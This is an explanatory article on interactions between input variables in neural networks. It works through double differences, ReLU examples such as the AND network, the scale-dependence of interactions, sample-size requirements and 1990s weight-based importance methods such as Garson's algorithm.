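# Interactions between input variables in neural networks: why they are hard to read and how they are measured

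## Main effects and interactions, shown in a network with three weights

A neural network is a mathematical function that computes an output from a list of values, called inputs. It might compute the price of a house from its size and location, or the probability of a disease from a patient's genes. The function contains many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the outputs come close to the right answers in a set of examples.

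In such a function, the effect of one input can depend on the value of another. Statisticians call this an interaction and have had a formal test for it since Ronald Fisher introduced two-way analysis of variance in the 1920s. Neural networks are good at learning interactions without being told beforehand which inputs act together, but a trained network doesn't come with a list of the interactions it has learned. In *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026) write that standard networks often capture interactions "only implicitly".

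That list has practical uses. Doctors may want to compare the interactions in a risk model with those they know from the medical literature, as Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2018) suggest in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*. An interaction can also be a discovery in itself. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) analysed data on bird numbers and found a strong interaction between time and location. A fatal eye disease was spreading slowly out of the northeastern United States, so the yearly change in bird numbers depended on where the birds lived.

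### House prices with and without an interaction

*Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes two made-up models that predict house prices from size and location.

| Location | Size | Additive model | Model with an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | small | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| bad | big | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| good | small | 200,000 | 200,000 |
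| good | big | 300,000 | 400,000 |

In the additive model, the price is 150,000, plus 100,000 if the house is big, plus 50,000 if the location is good. The 100,000 is the main effect of size, meaning the part of the output that depends on size alone. The 50,000 is the main effect of location. A function is additive when it equals a sum of functions that each depend on one input.

In the other model, a big house in a good location costs 400,000, and no pair of separate effects reproduces all four prices. To match them, we have to add an interaction term to the sum of the separate effects, an extra 100,000 that applies only when the house is big and the location is good.

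The simplest measure of an interaction between two inputs is the double difference. Write each input as 0 or 1 (1 for a big house, 1 for a good location) and call the model f. The double difference is then

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

Reordering the same four terms gives [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)], which is the effect of the first input when the second is 1, minus its effect when the second is 0. In the model with an interaction, a bigger house costs 200,000 more in a good location and 100,000 more in a bad one, so the double difference is 100,000. In the additive model, it costs 100,000 more in both locations, so the double difference is zero.

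Epidemiologists call this formula the interaction contrast when f is the risk of a disease and the inputs are two risk factors, as in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*. Li and colleagues, who use it to score trained networks, call it a four-point contrast.

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) explains geometrically why a nonzero double difference proves an interaction. The four outputs can be plotted as heights above the corners of a rectangle. If each input has only two possible values, every additive function matches a plane at those corners. The function is therefore additive exactly when one plane passes through all four points, and the size of the double difference measures how far the points are from lying on a plane. For a very small rectangle, the double difference divided by the rectangle's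 area approximates the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂x1∂x2, which is the rate at which the slope along one input changes as the other input changes.

A positive double difference means that two inputs together do more than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that they do less. Max Kuhn and Kjell Johnson call the first kind of interaction synergistic and the second antagonistic in *Detecting Interaction Effects*, a chapter of their textbook on feature engineering. Their example of synergy is water and fertilizer on a field of corn. The field yields nothing with fertilizer alone, some corn with water alone, and the most with the right amounts of both.

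Kuhn and Johnson also describe a case in which neither input has any effect on average. Take f = 2·x1·x2, with inputs that are −1 or 1. The output is 2 when the inputs agree and −2 when they differ. Changing x1 does not change the output averaged over x2, and the same holds with the inputs swapped, yet the double difference over the four input combinations is 8. Discarding inputs that have no main effect would therefore discard the whole function. Kuhn and Johnson consider this case rare in real data.

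### The general definition

Most networks have more than two inputs, and most inputs have more than two values. Sorokina and colleagues gave a definition that covers these cases, and Tsang and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2018. Two inputs xi and xj do not interact in f if f is the sum of two functions, one that leaves out xi and one that leaves out xj. If no such sum exists, they interact. For a larger set of inputs I, the test is whether there are functions fi that satisfy

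f(x) = Σ fi(x without xi), with one term for each i in I.

Each term can be any function that does not depend on its own input. If no choice of such functions makes the equation true, f has an interaction among all the inputs in I. The order of the interaction is the number of inputs in I, so an interaction between two inputs has order two.

The example that Tsang and colleagues use is

x1x2 + sin(x2 + x3 + x4).

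In the function x1x2 + sin(x2 + x3 + x4), x1 and x3 do not interact, because the product leaves out x3 and the sine leaves out x1. But x1 and x2 do interact, because the slope of the function along x1 is x2. If the function were a sum of one part without x1 and another without x2, that slope would not depend on x2. The sine contains a third-order interaction among x2, x3 and x4. Differentiating it once with respect to each of the three gives −cos(x2 + x3 + x4), whereas any sum of terms that each leave out one of the three would give zero.

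An interaction of order three can exist only if all three pairs inside it also interact, so here x2 and x3, x2 and x4, and x3 and x4 all interact. But three inputs can all interact in pairs without an interaction of order three. Sorokina and colleagues give the example x1x2 + x2x3 + x1x3, where each pair has its own product but no product contains all three inputs.

The definition allows interactions that are not products of inputs. Older statistical methods mostly looked for products, so they could miss interactions of other shapes, including bends, which matter most in a neural network.

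### The same three weights, with and without an interaction

*Neural Networks*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2024), describes the parts of a network. Each connection between nodes has a weight, the number by which it multiplies the signal it carries. A hidden unit is a node between the inputs and the output. It adds up the weighted signals that reach it, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, one whose graph is not a straight line. The simplest such function in common use is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

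Günther, Wawro and Bammann (2009) point out in *Neural networks for modeling gene-gene interactions in association studies* that a network with no hidden units and the usual S-shaped output function is algebraically the same as logistic regression, and that its weights are the regression coefficients.

Now take the smallest network that can hold an interaction. It has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output, and so three connections: one from each input to the hidden unit, and one from the hidden unit to the output. Set all three weights to 1. The network computes

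y = ReLU(x1 + x2 + b),

where b is the bias of the hidden unit. Let each input be 0 or 1, and compare two values of b.

| x1, x2 | Sum, b = −1 | Output, b = −1 | Sum, b = 0 | Output, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Double difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With b = −1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The network therefore computes the logical operation AND, and we call it the AND network. Neither input affects the output unless the other is 1, and the double difference is 1. With b = 0, the network adds its inputs, and the double difference is 0. The three weights are the same in both cases, so someone who read only the weights could not tell which network has the interaction.

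The columns of sums show that the interaction comes from the ReLU. Neither network has an interaction before the ReLU, because a weighted sum is always additive. In the AND network, the ReLU raises one of the four sums, the −1 at (0,0), to zero, so the four points no longer lie on one plane. With b = 0, no sum is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing and the unit just adds its inputs.

As b falls from 0 to −1, the double difference rises steadily from 0 to 1. It then returns to 0 as b falls to −2, and at −2 and below the unit outputs zero for all four combinations. When the sum is never negative, the unit just adds the effects of the inputs. So the unit produces an interaction only when zero, the point where it bends, lies strictly between the smallest and largest sums the inputs can produce.

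The interaction depends on the range of the inputs as well as the bias. Tsang and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, cite ReLU(x1 + x2) as a standard example of an interaction. The table shows no interaction for this function, listed there with b = 0, because the inputs are 0 or 1. If the inputs are −1 or 1 instead, the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 2, and the double difference is 2. A double difference of zero therefore rules out an interaction only on the four input combinations used to calculate it.

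The interaction also depends on the nonlinear function. Jurafsky and Martin use the same input weights and biases in a perceptron, an early kind of unit that outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. It again computes AND when b = −1, but when b = 0 it computes OR, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1 and a double difference of −1.

### Where signals meet

A network can have nonlinear units and still have no interactions between its inputs. For example, ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) is additive because each input passes through its own unit and the two outputs are simply added. Tsang and colleagues proved that, in networks whose output is a weighted sum of the last hidden units, inputs can interact only if at least one hidden unit receives all of them, directly or through other units. Their detection algorithm, NID, builds on this result.

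If the output is a weighted sum of hidden units, its double difference is the same weighted sum of the units' double differences. For example, Jurafsky and Martin's network for XOR ("one or the other, but not both") uses the two hidden units from the table, with output weights of 1 for the unit with b = 0 and −2 for the AND unit. The outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. (The output node applies another ReLU, which leaves these values unchanged.) The double difference is 1 × 0 + (−2) × 1 = −2, so the whole interaction comes from the AND unit.

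The same arithmetic allows interactions to vanish. Tsang and colleagues give a case that, with all input weights set to 1, reads

ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) = x1 + x2.

When the inputs can be negative as well as positive, each unit on the left has an interaction, but their difference has none. Tsang and colleagues think the weights of a trained network are highly unlikely to match so exactly. Even so, two interactions can mostly cancel without matching exactly, so the interaction at a single hidden unit can be much larger than any that remains in the output.

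### Interaction is not correlation

People might say that two things interact when they "go together". Sorokina and colleagues warn that even in technical work, some authors use the word to mean correlation between variables. Correlation describes how the inputs occur in the data, whereas an interaction describes what a function does with them.

The two networks in the table show the difference between correlation and interaction. If two coin tosses set the inputs of the AND network, the inputs are uncorrelated, but the double difference is 1. In the network with b = 0, the double difference is 0 even when the inputs are strongly correlated because they almost always have the same value.

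Geneticists also speak of biological interaction, meaning that one gene influences the effect of another. Günther and colleagues stress that this does not always coincide with a departure from additivity in a statistical model.

Correlation does make interactions harder to find, though. If the two inputs are equal in every training example, the network is trained only on (0,0) and (1,1). The AND network and the additive function (x1 + x2)/2 both output 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Both functions fit the examples perfectly, so the examples don't determine whether the trained network will contain an interaction.

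## Why an interaction is harder to read than a main effect

Statisticians fitted interactions long before neural networks existed, and in their simplest model an interaction is easy to read. The model is

y = a + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + c·x1·x2.

If both inputs are 0 or 1, the four outputs are a, a + b1, a + b2 and a + b1 + b2 + c, so the double difference is c. Fitting the model gives the interaction as a single number, alongside the numbers for the separate effects.

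Even so, statisticians found interactions harder to work with than main effects. There are far more interactions, they take more data to estimate, they can appear or disappear when the scale of the output changes, and people misread graphs of them. Neural networks have the same problems and one more, since no single number in a trained network corresponds to c.

### The number of possible interactions

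A network with p inputs has 2^p − p − 1 possible interactions, one for each of the 2^p subsets of inputs except the empty set and the p single inputs.

| Inputs | Main effects | Pairs | Triples | All sets of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 30 | 30 | 435 | 4,060 | 1,073,741,793 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Measuring an interaction also requires more outputs as its order rises. A double difference needs four outputs. The same kind of measure for an interaction of order d needs 2^d, one for each combination of the inputs' two values, so an interaction of order ten needs 1,024.

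Tsang and colleagues note that researchers run analysis of variance with two or three factors but rarely with four or more, because it takes too much computation. Another approach puts all candidate terms into one regression and uses the lasso, a fitting method that shrinks the coefficients of unhelpful terms to zero. The lasso is fast, but researchers have to specify every term beforehand, including its mathematical form.

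Running many tests also produces false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 10 main effects on pure noise yields 0.5 false positives on average, testing 45 pairs yields a little over two, and testing 435 pairs yields about 22. Stricter thresholds reduce false positives but make real interactions easier to miss.

A computer can check 435 pairs quickly, and the results narrow the search for interactions among more inputs. Inputs can interact as a group only if every pair among them interacts, so ruling out one pair among ten inputs also rules out the 255 larger sets that contain it. This helps only if most pairs don't interact. If a network contained a billion sizeable interactions, a fast algorithm might list them, but nobody could read the list. Methods for large networks therefore depend on the interactions being sparse, meaning only a few of the possible ones matter.

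### No weight of its own

A fully connected network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output has 55 connections, 50 into the hidden units and 5 out of them. Each connection runs from one input to one hidden unit, or from one hidden unit to the output, so none of them belongs to a pair of inputs. The inputs form 45 pairs, and each pair feeds into all five hidden units. A reader who wants to judge the pairs from the connection weights therefore has to consider 225 combinations of a pair and a hidden unit.

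At each meeting, the interaction depends on four numbers at once. Suppose that x1 and x2 reach a hidden unit with weights w1 and w2, that the unit has bias b and output weight v, and that all other inputs are zero. The unit then contributes

v · [ReLU(w1 + w2 + b) − ReLU(w1 + b) − ReLU(w2 + b) + ReLU(b)]

to the double difference. The same four numbers also do other work. The weight w1 helps to determine the main effect of x1 and the interactions of x1 with all nine other inputs, so changing it to adjust one interaction can disturb the other eight.

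The other inputs also affect the interaction, because they shift the sum in the same way as the bias. When x3 is 0, the unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3) adds x1 and x2 (each 0 or 1), and their double difference is 0. When x3 is 1, the unit becomes the AND network, and the double difference is 1. So the strength of the interaction between x1 and x2 isn't one number, even for a single unit with known weights. With eight other binary inputs, there are 256 settings, and each can have its own double difference. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, in *Interactions and computer experiments*, give a similar example, in which a product of two inputs enters the function only when another input exceeds 0.5. They call such interactions context-specific.

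Each added layer multiplies the paths from input to output. In a network with hidden layers of 140, 100, 60 and 20 units, each input reaches the output by 140 × 100 × 60 × 20 = 16.8 million paths. Signals from any two inputs can meet at any of the 320 hidden units, so the 45 pairs among ten inputs have 14,400 possible meetings. Main effects are also spread over these paths, so they have no weight of their own either. Measuring an interaction is still harder, because it requires finding out what happens where two or more inputs come together rather than following one input.

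Multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers adds up all 16.8 million paths at once, and NID uses a calculation of this kind. The totals can indicate which inputs have strong routes to a common unit. But they leave out where each unit's response bends, so they cannot distinguish the AND network from the adding network in the previous section, which had identical weights. Researchers who drew the connections in interpretation diagrams in the 1990s had the same problem with much smaller networks.

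The alternative is to compare the network's outputs without analyzing its weights. A double difference takes four runs of the network, no matter how many layers it has. But like the double difference of x1 and x2 above, it holds only for the values the other inputs had during those runs.

### XOR and parity

First finding the inputs with main effects and then testing interactions only among those shortens the search, but it misses the interaction in XOR, for the same reason as in Kuhn and Johnson's example in the previous section. If all four combinations of inputs are equally common, the average output is 0.5 for either value of x1 and for either value of x2. Both main effects are zero, so the search never tests x1 and x2 together.

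Parity extends XOR to any number of inputs. Its output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. With three inputs, knowing x1 and x2 doesn't help predict the output, because x3 still determines whether it is 0 or 1, and the average output stays at 0.5. With ten inputs, the average stays at 0.5 until all ten are fixed. All the main effects are zero, and so are the averaged interactions of the 1,012 sets of two to nine inputs, so the function consists entirely of an interaction of order ten.

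Suppose a network has 30 inputs and computes the parity of three of them. One way to find those three is to compare the network's average output with single inputs held fixed, then pairs, then triples. Single inputs and pairs show no effect, so the search may have to try all 4,060 triples. If the parity involves ten of the 30 inputs, there are about 30 million sets of that size.

The averaging causes the problem. In three-input parity, the double difference of x1 and x2 is −2 when x3 is 0 and +2 when x3 is 1, so the two values cancel in the average. The pair does interact under the general definition, so the rule about pairs inside larger interactions still holds. A search that uses the absolute value of each double difference will find the pair.

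Someone who can run the network freely can use an even simpler test, changing one input while holding the others fixed and seeing whether the output changes. For parity, the output always changes if that input belongs to the function and never changes if it doesn't, so thirty such tests are enough to identify the ten relevant inputs. This is usually impossible with a fixed dataset, because hardly any two records will differ in only one of the 30 inputs.

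The main effects in XOR cancel exactly only when the inputs are balanced. If x2 is 1 in only a tenth of cases, x1 has a main effect of 0.8, because main effects generally depend on the distribution of inputs. Perfect cancellation may be rare in practice, as Kuhn and Johnson suppose, but partial cancellation is enough to mislead a search, since an input with a small main effect can still have a large interaction.

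### Curves, surfaces and readers

A plot of a main effect is a curve, with the input on one axis and its effect on the other. Two interacting inputs need a surface, and three need a family of surfaces, one for each value of the third input. If each input takes 20 values, the curve has 20 points, the surface has 400 and the family has 8,000.

People have trouble reading even a graph of two inputs and an output. In *Comparing the Efficacy of Static and Dynamic Graph Types*, Hood, Graber and Brase (2020) gave 128 undergraduates a short tutorial and then showed each of them 48 graphs of two continuous inputs and an output. Some graphs used colour for one of the variables, and others were three-dimensional. The students had to say whether each graph contained main effects, an interaction, both or neither, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The statistical model they fitted implies that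 a typical student shown a coloured scatterplot would recognise a graph with only main effects about 59% of the time and one with only an interaction about 31% of the time.

Being able to rotate a three-dimensional plot helped the students see main effects but didn't solve the problem with interactions. Most were first-year psychology students, so people who work with data might do better.

Even a graph with four bars allows six comparisons between pairs of bars, in addition to the main effects and the interaction. In *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, Boger and Franconeri (2024) put an absurd pattern into such graphs, for example a child who gets shorter between the ages of 10 and 12, and gave viewers 15 seconds. When the two bars for that child stood apart, 44% of viewers missed the pattern, and when they stood side by side, nobody did, though only 20 viewers saw each graph.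 In a larger, preregistered comparison about phone battery life, 58% missed the pattern when the bars stood apart and 32% when they stood side by side. The layout of a graph can therefore help a great deal, provided that its designer already knows which comparison matters.

In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested how many interacting inputs people can handle. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this type of data. Each problem showed an interaction as a bar graph about an everyday subject such as cakes, and participants completed a description by choosing the words that made it match the bars. A description might cover how much people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, how that preference differs between chocolate and carrot cakes, and how this difference changes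 with further variables.

All the variables had two values. Halford and colleagues compared one interaction of order three with two interactions of order two, which together had the same number of bars and a similar amount of text, to separate the effect of order from that of the amount of information. They also compared one interaction of order four with two of order three. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from order three to order four, and at order five the participants did no better than chance. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study, participants made remarks such as "I kept losing information".

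In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave the same kind of task to 86 college students, most of whom knew little about interactions beforehand. Each student solved two problems of every type.

| Type of problem | Students who got both right | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Two interactions of order two | 75 (87%) | 24 seconds |
| One interaction of order three | 65 (76%) | 36 seconds |
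| Two interactions of order three | 63 (73%) | 52 seconds |
| One interaction of order four | 50 (58%) | 65 seconds |

More than half of the students could handle interactions of order four after some practice, so performance did not suddenly collapse there. But in both comparisons, the matched problems differed in the expected direction, even though the amount to read was about the same.

These experiments concern patterns that a reader has to work out bar by bar, but some high-order interactions have a short description. A machine that starts only when five switches are all on has an interaction of order five, yet it is easy to understand. So for interactions above order two, a rule in words can work where a graph fails. An irregular pattern over five inputs has no such rule, and a better graph won't make it easy to understand.

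### The scale of the output

Whether two inputs interact can depend on the units of the output. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, explain this with a 100-kilometre car journey. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The starting speed and the increase therefore interact when the output is travel time, but not when it is the final speed, which is just their sum.

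The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus brought this problem to the attention of memory researchers in *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978). He argued that researchers who measure the probability of a correct response are interested in an underlying quantity, such as the amount of information in memory. Unless they know how that quantity relates to the probability, they may not be able to infer anything about memory from an interaction in the probabilities.

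The same question arises for networks that output a probability. Such a network typically first computes a logit z, which is the logarithm of the odds and can be any number. It then converts z into a probability with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If each of two inputs adds 2 to the logit, their effects on the logit are additive, whatever the bias.

| Bias | Logits for (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | Probabilities | Double difference of the probabilities |
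|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 2, 4 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.88, 0.98 | −0.28 |
| −2 | −2, 0, 0, 2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 |
| −4 | −4, −2, −2, 0 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.12, 0.50 | +0.28 |

With a bias of 0, one input already brings the probability to 0.88, so the other can raise it only a little more. With a bias of −4, either input alone barely raises the probability above zero, but both together bring it to 0.5. An analyst who looks at probabilities would call the inputs antagonistic in the first network and synergistic in the second, though both networks have the same weights and neither has an interaction in its logits. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list yes-or-no outcomes and scales with a floor or ceiling among the situations where interactions appear and disappear in this way.

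An interaction is removable if some monotonic change in the scale of the output, one that keeps larger outputs larger, makes the function additive. The interaction in the house prices from the previous section is removable, because relabeling the top price of 400,000 as 300,000 and leaving the other three alone keeps the prices in order and makes them additive. The interaction still matters to a buyer, who pays the original price.

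No monotonic change of scale can remove an interaction that reverses the direction of an effect. In XOR, x1 raises the output when x2 is 0 and lowers it when x2 is 1. A monotonic change preserves the order of the outputs, so one effect stays positive and the other stays negative. The double difference, which is the difference between these two effects, therefore cannot become zero.

Cases such as AND fall in between: x1 has no effect when x2 is 0 and a positive effect when x2 is 1. Strictly, this interaction isn't removable either, because a zero effect remains zero on every scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues call it borderline because an experiment can't distinguish an effect of exactly zero from one too small to detect. This problem doesn't arise in a ReLU network, because its outputs are exact. If the hidden unit has an S-shaped function instead, the effect of x1 when x2 is 0 may be tiny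 but positive, and the interaction becomes removable.

Few researchers seem to distinguish these cases. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed graphs of invented experiments to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, and only four recognised the removable interaction as removable. They also examined 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and classified four as clearly crossing, which means no change of scale could remove them.

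With more inputs, one change of scale has to remove all the interactions at once. For smooth functions, Borgonovo and colleagues cite a condition that the statistician Henry Scheffé published in 1959. A function g has only removable interactions if there is a single function ω such that

∂²g/∂xi∂xj = ω(g) · (∂g/∂xi) · (∂g/∂xj)

for every pair of inputs. Take g = x1·x2 with positive inputs. The left side is 1 and the product of the two slopes is x2·x1, which equals g, so ω(g) = 1/g works. The matching change of scale is the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

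Adding a third input gives g = x1·x2 + x3. The mixed derivative for x1 and x3 is zero, so ω must be zero for that pair, but it must be nonzero for x1 and x2. No smooth change of scale can therefore make this function additive. A logarithm, for example, would create an interaction between x1 and x3. With ten inputs, the same ω has to satisfy 45 equations, one for each pair, so a change of scale will more often rearrange a network's interactions than remove them all.

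Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that when a function switches between formulas in different regions, as ReLU networks do, no change of the output's scale can remove the interactions caused by the switching. This isn't always true if the change of scale can also switch formulas. For example, a "leaky" ReLU might halve negative sums instead of setting them to zero. If a single unit of this kind receives x1 + x2, doubling its negative outputs restores x1 + x2, which has no interaction. This usually doesn't work when several units switch at different points, so the conclusion is still a reasonable guide for larger networks.

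Analysts can deal with much of this by stating which scale they use and checking whether the direction of an effect reverses. They can't choose the scale by calculation, because the choice depends on the purpose. Logits are convenient for studying how a network combines evidence, since the contributions of the last hidden units add up on that scale. A doctor who wants to know how many patients two treatments would save needs probabilities.

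### Noise and sample size

Interactions are also harder to establish from data. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, has a rule of thumb that estimating an interaction takes 16 times as large a sample as estimating a main effect. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives it from an experiment with N people, split equally between two groups, a and b. Half of each group receives a treatment. Individual outcomes vary around their average with standard deviation σ.

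The estimated main effect is the difference between two averages, each over N/2 people. An average over n people has variance σ²/n, and when independent averages are added or subtracted, their variances add. The estimate therefore has variance 2 × σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N. The square root of this, 2σ/√N, is the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimate.

The estimated interaction is the treatment effect in one group minus the effect in the other. It combines four averages, each over N/4 people, so its variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N. Its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the main effect.

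Gelman then assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. Because its standard error is also twice as large, the ratio of the interaction to its standard error is a quarter of the ratio for the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so raising the interaction's ratio to match takes 4² = 16 times as many people. The doubled standard error follows from the design, but the half-sized interaction is a judgement about what researchers usually find, and a different size would change the factor of 16.

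| Effect in group a | Effect in group b | Main effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |

A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect at the usual threshold has about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times too large, because only exaggerated estimates pass the threshold.

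MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial from a brain research unit in Cambridge, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its simulated experiments with 40 people, main effects and interactions each had about a 35% chance of being detected. The simulations code each input as −1 or 1 and give the two inputs and their product equal coefficients. With this coding, a coefficient of 1 means a main effect of 2 but a double difference of 4, so the interaction is twice as large as the main effect, as in the last row of the table. The tutorial uses the same arithmetic as Gelman but takes a different size of interaction as the normal case.

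The AND network also belongs in the last row, with a main effect of 0.5 and an interaction of 1. Its interaction would be as easy to detect in noisy data as its main effect. Milder interactions, which only strengthen or weaken an effect, take more data to detect. In an example from the research-methods blog Data Colada, a study has 100 people in two groups, and a follow-up tests whether a second factor weakens the effect. If the factor removes 70% of the effect, the follow-up needs 800 people.

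Gelman's derivation extends to higher-order interactions. Each additional input halves the number of people in each average and doubles the number of averages, so the standard error doubles again. If the size of the effect also halves with each additional input, a three-way interaction needs 256 times the sample size of a main effect.

Imprecise measurements make an interaction even harder to read, because multiplying two inputs also combines their errors. A narrow range of input values has the same effect. In the tutorial's example, two independent inputs have standard deviations of about 0.7, but their product has a standard deviation of only 0.5, which leaves less variation for a regression to use.

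The only general way to reduce this noise in measurements of the world is to collect more data. The networks discussed so far always return the same output for the same inputs, so their double differences have no sampling error. Doctors can find out exactly how a risk model combines age and blood pressure for a given patient. But they still need data from enough patients to find out whether age and blood pressure really combine that way, and a network trained on too few patients may have learned an interaction that exists only in its sample.

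## Reading small networks from their connection weights, 1991 to 2006

In the 1990s, ecologists, hydrologists and epidemiologists began to use neural networks where they had previously used regression. They could read each variable's effect from its regression coefficient, and they wanted something similar from a network. Their networks usually had one hidden layer and a few inputs, so they looked to the connection weights, which were few enough to print in a table.

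R-universe's *Package 'NeuralNetTools'*, the manual of a program for analysing neural networks, explains that a network has far more weights than a regression has coefficients. These weights let it represent many interactions but make the effect of any one variable hard to interpret.

### Scores for single inputs

In 1991, G. D. Garson published an algorithm that divides the credit for a network's output among its inputs. It scores inputs one at a time and doesn't look for interactions, but later attempts to find interactions started from the same products of weights. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, a paper from 2003, describe the calculation:

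1. For each path from an input through a hidden unit to the output, multiply the two weights on the path.
2. At each hidden unit, take the absolute values of these products and divide each by their total. The result is each input's share of that unit.
3. Add up each input's shares over all hidden units, and divide by the total for all inputs.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, A and B:

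y = ReLU(2x1 + x2) − ReLU(2x1 − x2).

Networks of the time mostly had S-shaped hidden units, but ReLU keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product for x1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × (−1) = −2 | Sum: 0 |
| Product for x2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | (−1) × (−1) = 1 | Sum: 2 |
| Garson's share for x1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Importance: 67% |
| Garson's share for x2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Importance: 33% |

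Garson's algorithm gives x1 twice the importance of x2. If we add up the products with their signs instead, x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 2. Ecologists call this signed sum the overall connection weight.

Neither score matches what the network does. For inputs of 0 or 1, its outputs at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) are 0, 0, 1 and 2. On average, x1 raises the output by 0.5 and x2 raises it by 1.5. Garson's algorithm overrates x1 because it ignores signs, so it counts two opposing paths as if they worked together. Kingston and colleagues warn about this case. The signed sum underrates x1, giving it a score of zero even though x1 adds 1 to the output when x2 is 1. The double difference is 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1, so x1 interacts with x2 despite its zero score.

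Garson's algorithm also has a less obvious flaw. All the products at a hidden unit contain the same output weight, so it cancels in the second step, and a hidden unit that barely affects the output counts as much as one that dominates it. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, a study of enzymes that break down dye, gives the formula both with and without the output weights.

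Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, compared the scores on simulated data with known relationships, so they could check each method's ranking of the inputs against the correct one. A comparison published the year before had tested eight methods on real ecological data, where nobody knows the variables' true importance. In the simulated data, the average similarity to the correct ranking was 0.92 for the signed sum and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm, the most popular among ecologists, had the lowest average.

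The signed sum can do well because it would equal the slope of the output along an input if the hidden units were linear. It remains a good approximation as long as the units stay on the nearly straight part of their curves. But interactions come from the curved parts, and Olden and colleagues tested only how well the methods rank single inputs. Their result is a good reason to prefer the signed sum to Garson's algorithm, but it doesn't show that either can find an interaction.

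### The interpretation diagram and its rule of opposite signs

Özesmi and Özesmi introduced the neural interpretation diagram in 1999, in work on red-winged blackbirds and marsh wrens that share freshwater marshes. The diagram shows the network's nodes with a line for each connection. A thicker line means a larger weight, and the shading of the line gives its sign. (Ecologists often shorten the name to NID, the same letters as the unrelated detection algorithm of 2017.)

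To see how an input affects the output, we follow its connections through the hidden units. The input raises the output through a hidden unit if the weights into and out of that unit have the same sign, and lowers it if the signs differ. A further rule, which Kingston and colleagues also give, is that two inputs interact if they enter the same hidden unit with weights of opposite signs.

The rule works in the example above. Both inputs enter unit A with positive weights, and A only adds them because its sum is never negative. They enter unit B with weights of 2 and −1, and its sum is −1 at (0,1). The ReLU raises that sum to zero, which produces the whole interaction.

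But someone who uses the rule to search for interactions would miss the one in the AND network, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Both weights are 1, so their signs agree, yet the double difference is 1. This doesn't contradict the rule, which leaves open whether inputs with matching signs interact.

It also finds interactions that don't exist. In ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1), the weights have opposite signs, but for inputs of 0 or 1 the sums are 1, 2, 0 and 1. None is negative, so the unit computes x1 − x2 + 1, which is additive.

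Two inputs can push a unit in opposite directions without their effects depending on each other. A household's savings equal its income minus its spending, and an extra 100 of income adds 100 to savings however much the household spends. The rule may appeal because two such inputs seem to work against each other.

Recoding an input shows that no rule based on signs alone can work. Suppose that x2 is 1 for smokers and 0 for non-smokers, and a colleague prefers to code non-smokers as 1. The new input is u = 1 − x2, and the AND network becomes

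ReLU(x1 + (1 − u) − 1) = ReLU(x1 − u).

The network still gives every person the same output, so the interaction between the first input and smoking has only changed sign. But the weights are now 1 and −1, so the rule detects an interaction that it missed under the old coding.

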